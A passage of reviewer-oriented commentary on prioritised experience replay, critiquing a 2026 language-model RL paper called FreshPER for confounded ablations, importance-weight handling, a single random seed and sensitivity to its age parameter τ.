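The reviewer should also ask what number the program stores as a priority. Hessel and colleagues use the KL loss, which measures how far the predicted distribution of returns is from the target distribution and is zero when they match. Many programs minimise the cross-entropy instead, which equals the KL loss plus the entropy (the spread) of the target. The extra term doesn't depend on the network's prediction, so the gradients are identical. But it keeps the priority above zero whenever the target is uncertain, so the floor on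 priorities would matter much less. Two programs could therefore make the same update from a given transition but replay well-predicted transitions at very different rates.

### A 2026 paper on language models

FreshPER stores trajectories, which are complete attempts at a task, and gives each one the priority

p = (|r| + ε_p) · exp(−Δ / τ)

where r is the reward, Δ is the trajectory's age in training steps, and τ, 500 by default, controls how quickly old trajectories lose priority. The paper compares FreshPER with ordinary prioritised replay, which lacks the age term, and with an agent that uses each trajectory once and discards it. FreshPER had the highest peak score on all seven main tasks.

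The missing floor is more serious here than in Rainbow, because on five of the seven tasks an attempt either succeeds or fails. If a failure earns zero, its priority before the age term is just ε_p. With the paper's α of 0.6, the program would draw a success 16 times as often as a failure of the same age if ε_p were 0.01, and about 4,000 times as often if it were 10⁻⁶. If 30% of attempts succeed, failures would make up 13% of the draws in the first case and 0.06% in the second, where the model would learn almost entirely from replayed successes.

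The main comparison also needs a crossed ablation that runs each method with and without importance weights. The researchers conclude that the difference between FreshPER and ordinary prioritised replay isolates the effect of the age term, but according to the appendix, ordinary prioritised replay used importance weights and the default FreshPER did not.

On an image-based version of FrozenLake, in which the model crosses an icy grid, the peak success rate was 25% with ordinary prioritised replay and 63% with FreshPER. Training lasted only 100 steps, so even the oldest trajectory would be drawn 89% as often as a new one with the same reward, or about 70% as often if age is measured in updates, with three per step. It is hard to see how such a mild preference for new data could more than double the success rate.

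The importance weights are another possible cause. If the program normalised them over the whole buffer with a floor of 10⁻⁶, each replayed success would have a weight of only 0.036 in ordinary prioritised replay, against 1 in FreshPER. Replay would then have had little effect, which fits the 27% success rate of the agent without replay. This can't be the whole explanation, because on NQ Search, a question-answering task, ordinary prioritised replay did much worse than no replay (34% against 51%). Chance is also a possible cause, since the paper lists a single random seed, 42, for all experiments.

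A reviewer should ask for results from ordinary prioritised replay without importance weights on both tasks. In the nearest published test, FreshPER with importance weights added reached a peak success rate of 28.1% on a text version of FrozenLake, the same as ordinary prioritised replay in the main results.

Even the reported win on that text version is tiny, at 30.5% against 29.7% without replay. The paper lists a validation batch of 128, and the percentages match 39 and 38 successes, a difference of one attempt. The 30.5% doesn't match the peak for any of the three values of τ in the appendix (26.6%, 33.6% and 32.8%), so the reviewer should ask which run it came from.

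The baseline's settings help FreshPER on some tasks and may hurt it on others. For the smallest models, every agent used settings developed for replay, including the agent without replay. FreshPER's largest relative gain, 367% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, was therefore measured against a baseline without its usual settings. On NQ Search and the image tasks, all the agents used the usual settings for training without replay, and FreshPER still won. Those results are better evidence for the method, and repeating them with several seeds should come before any further tuning.

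A reviewer can use the public code to answer some of these questions, such as the value of ε_p and the normalisation scope, but not to recover the missing runs. The code can also show which trajectories the program deletes when the buffer is full. The paper is inconsistent on this point, because the text describes deleting those with the lowest priority and a table describes deleting the oldest.

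FreshPER's results on Sokoban also depend heavily on τ. The peak score was 2.30 with a τ of 500, 1.50 with 1,000 and −0.90 with 1,500, on a scale from −1 to 3. A method that fails at one of three values can still be useful. The other two values beat the 0.49 of the agent without replay, and anyone working on a similar task could search for a good τ. The reviewer can ask the researchers to state the range of τ that worked on each task and to include the search for τ when they report the method's compute.
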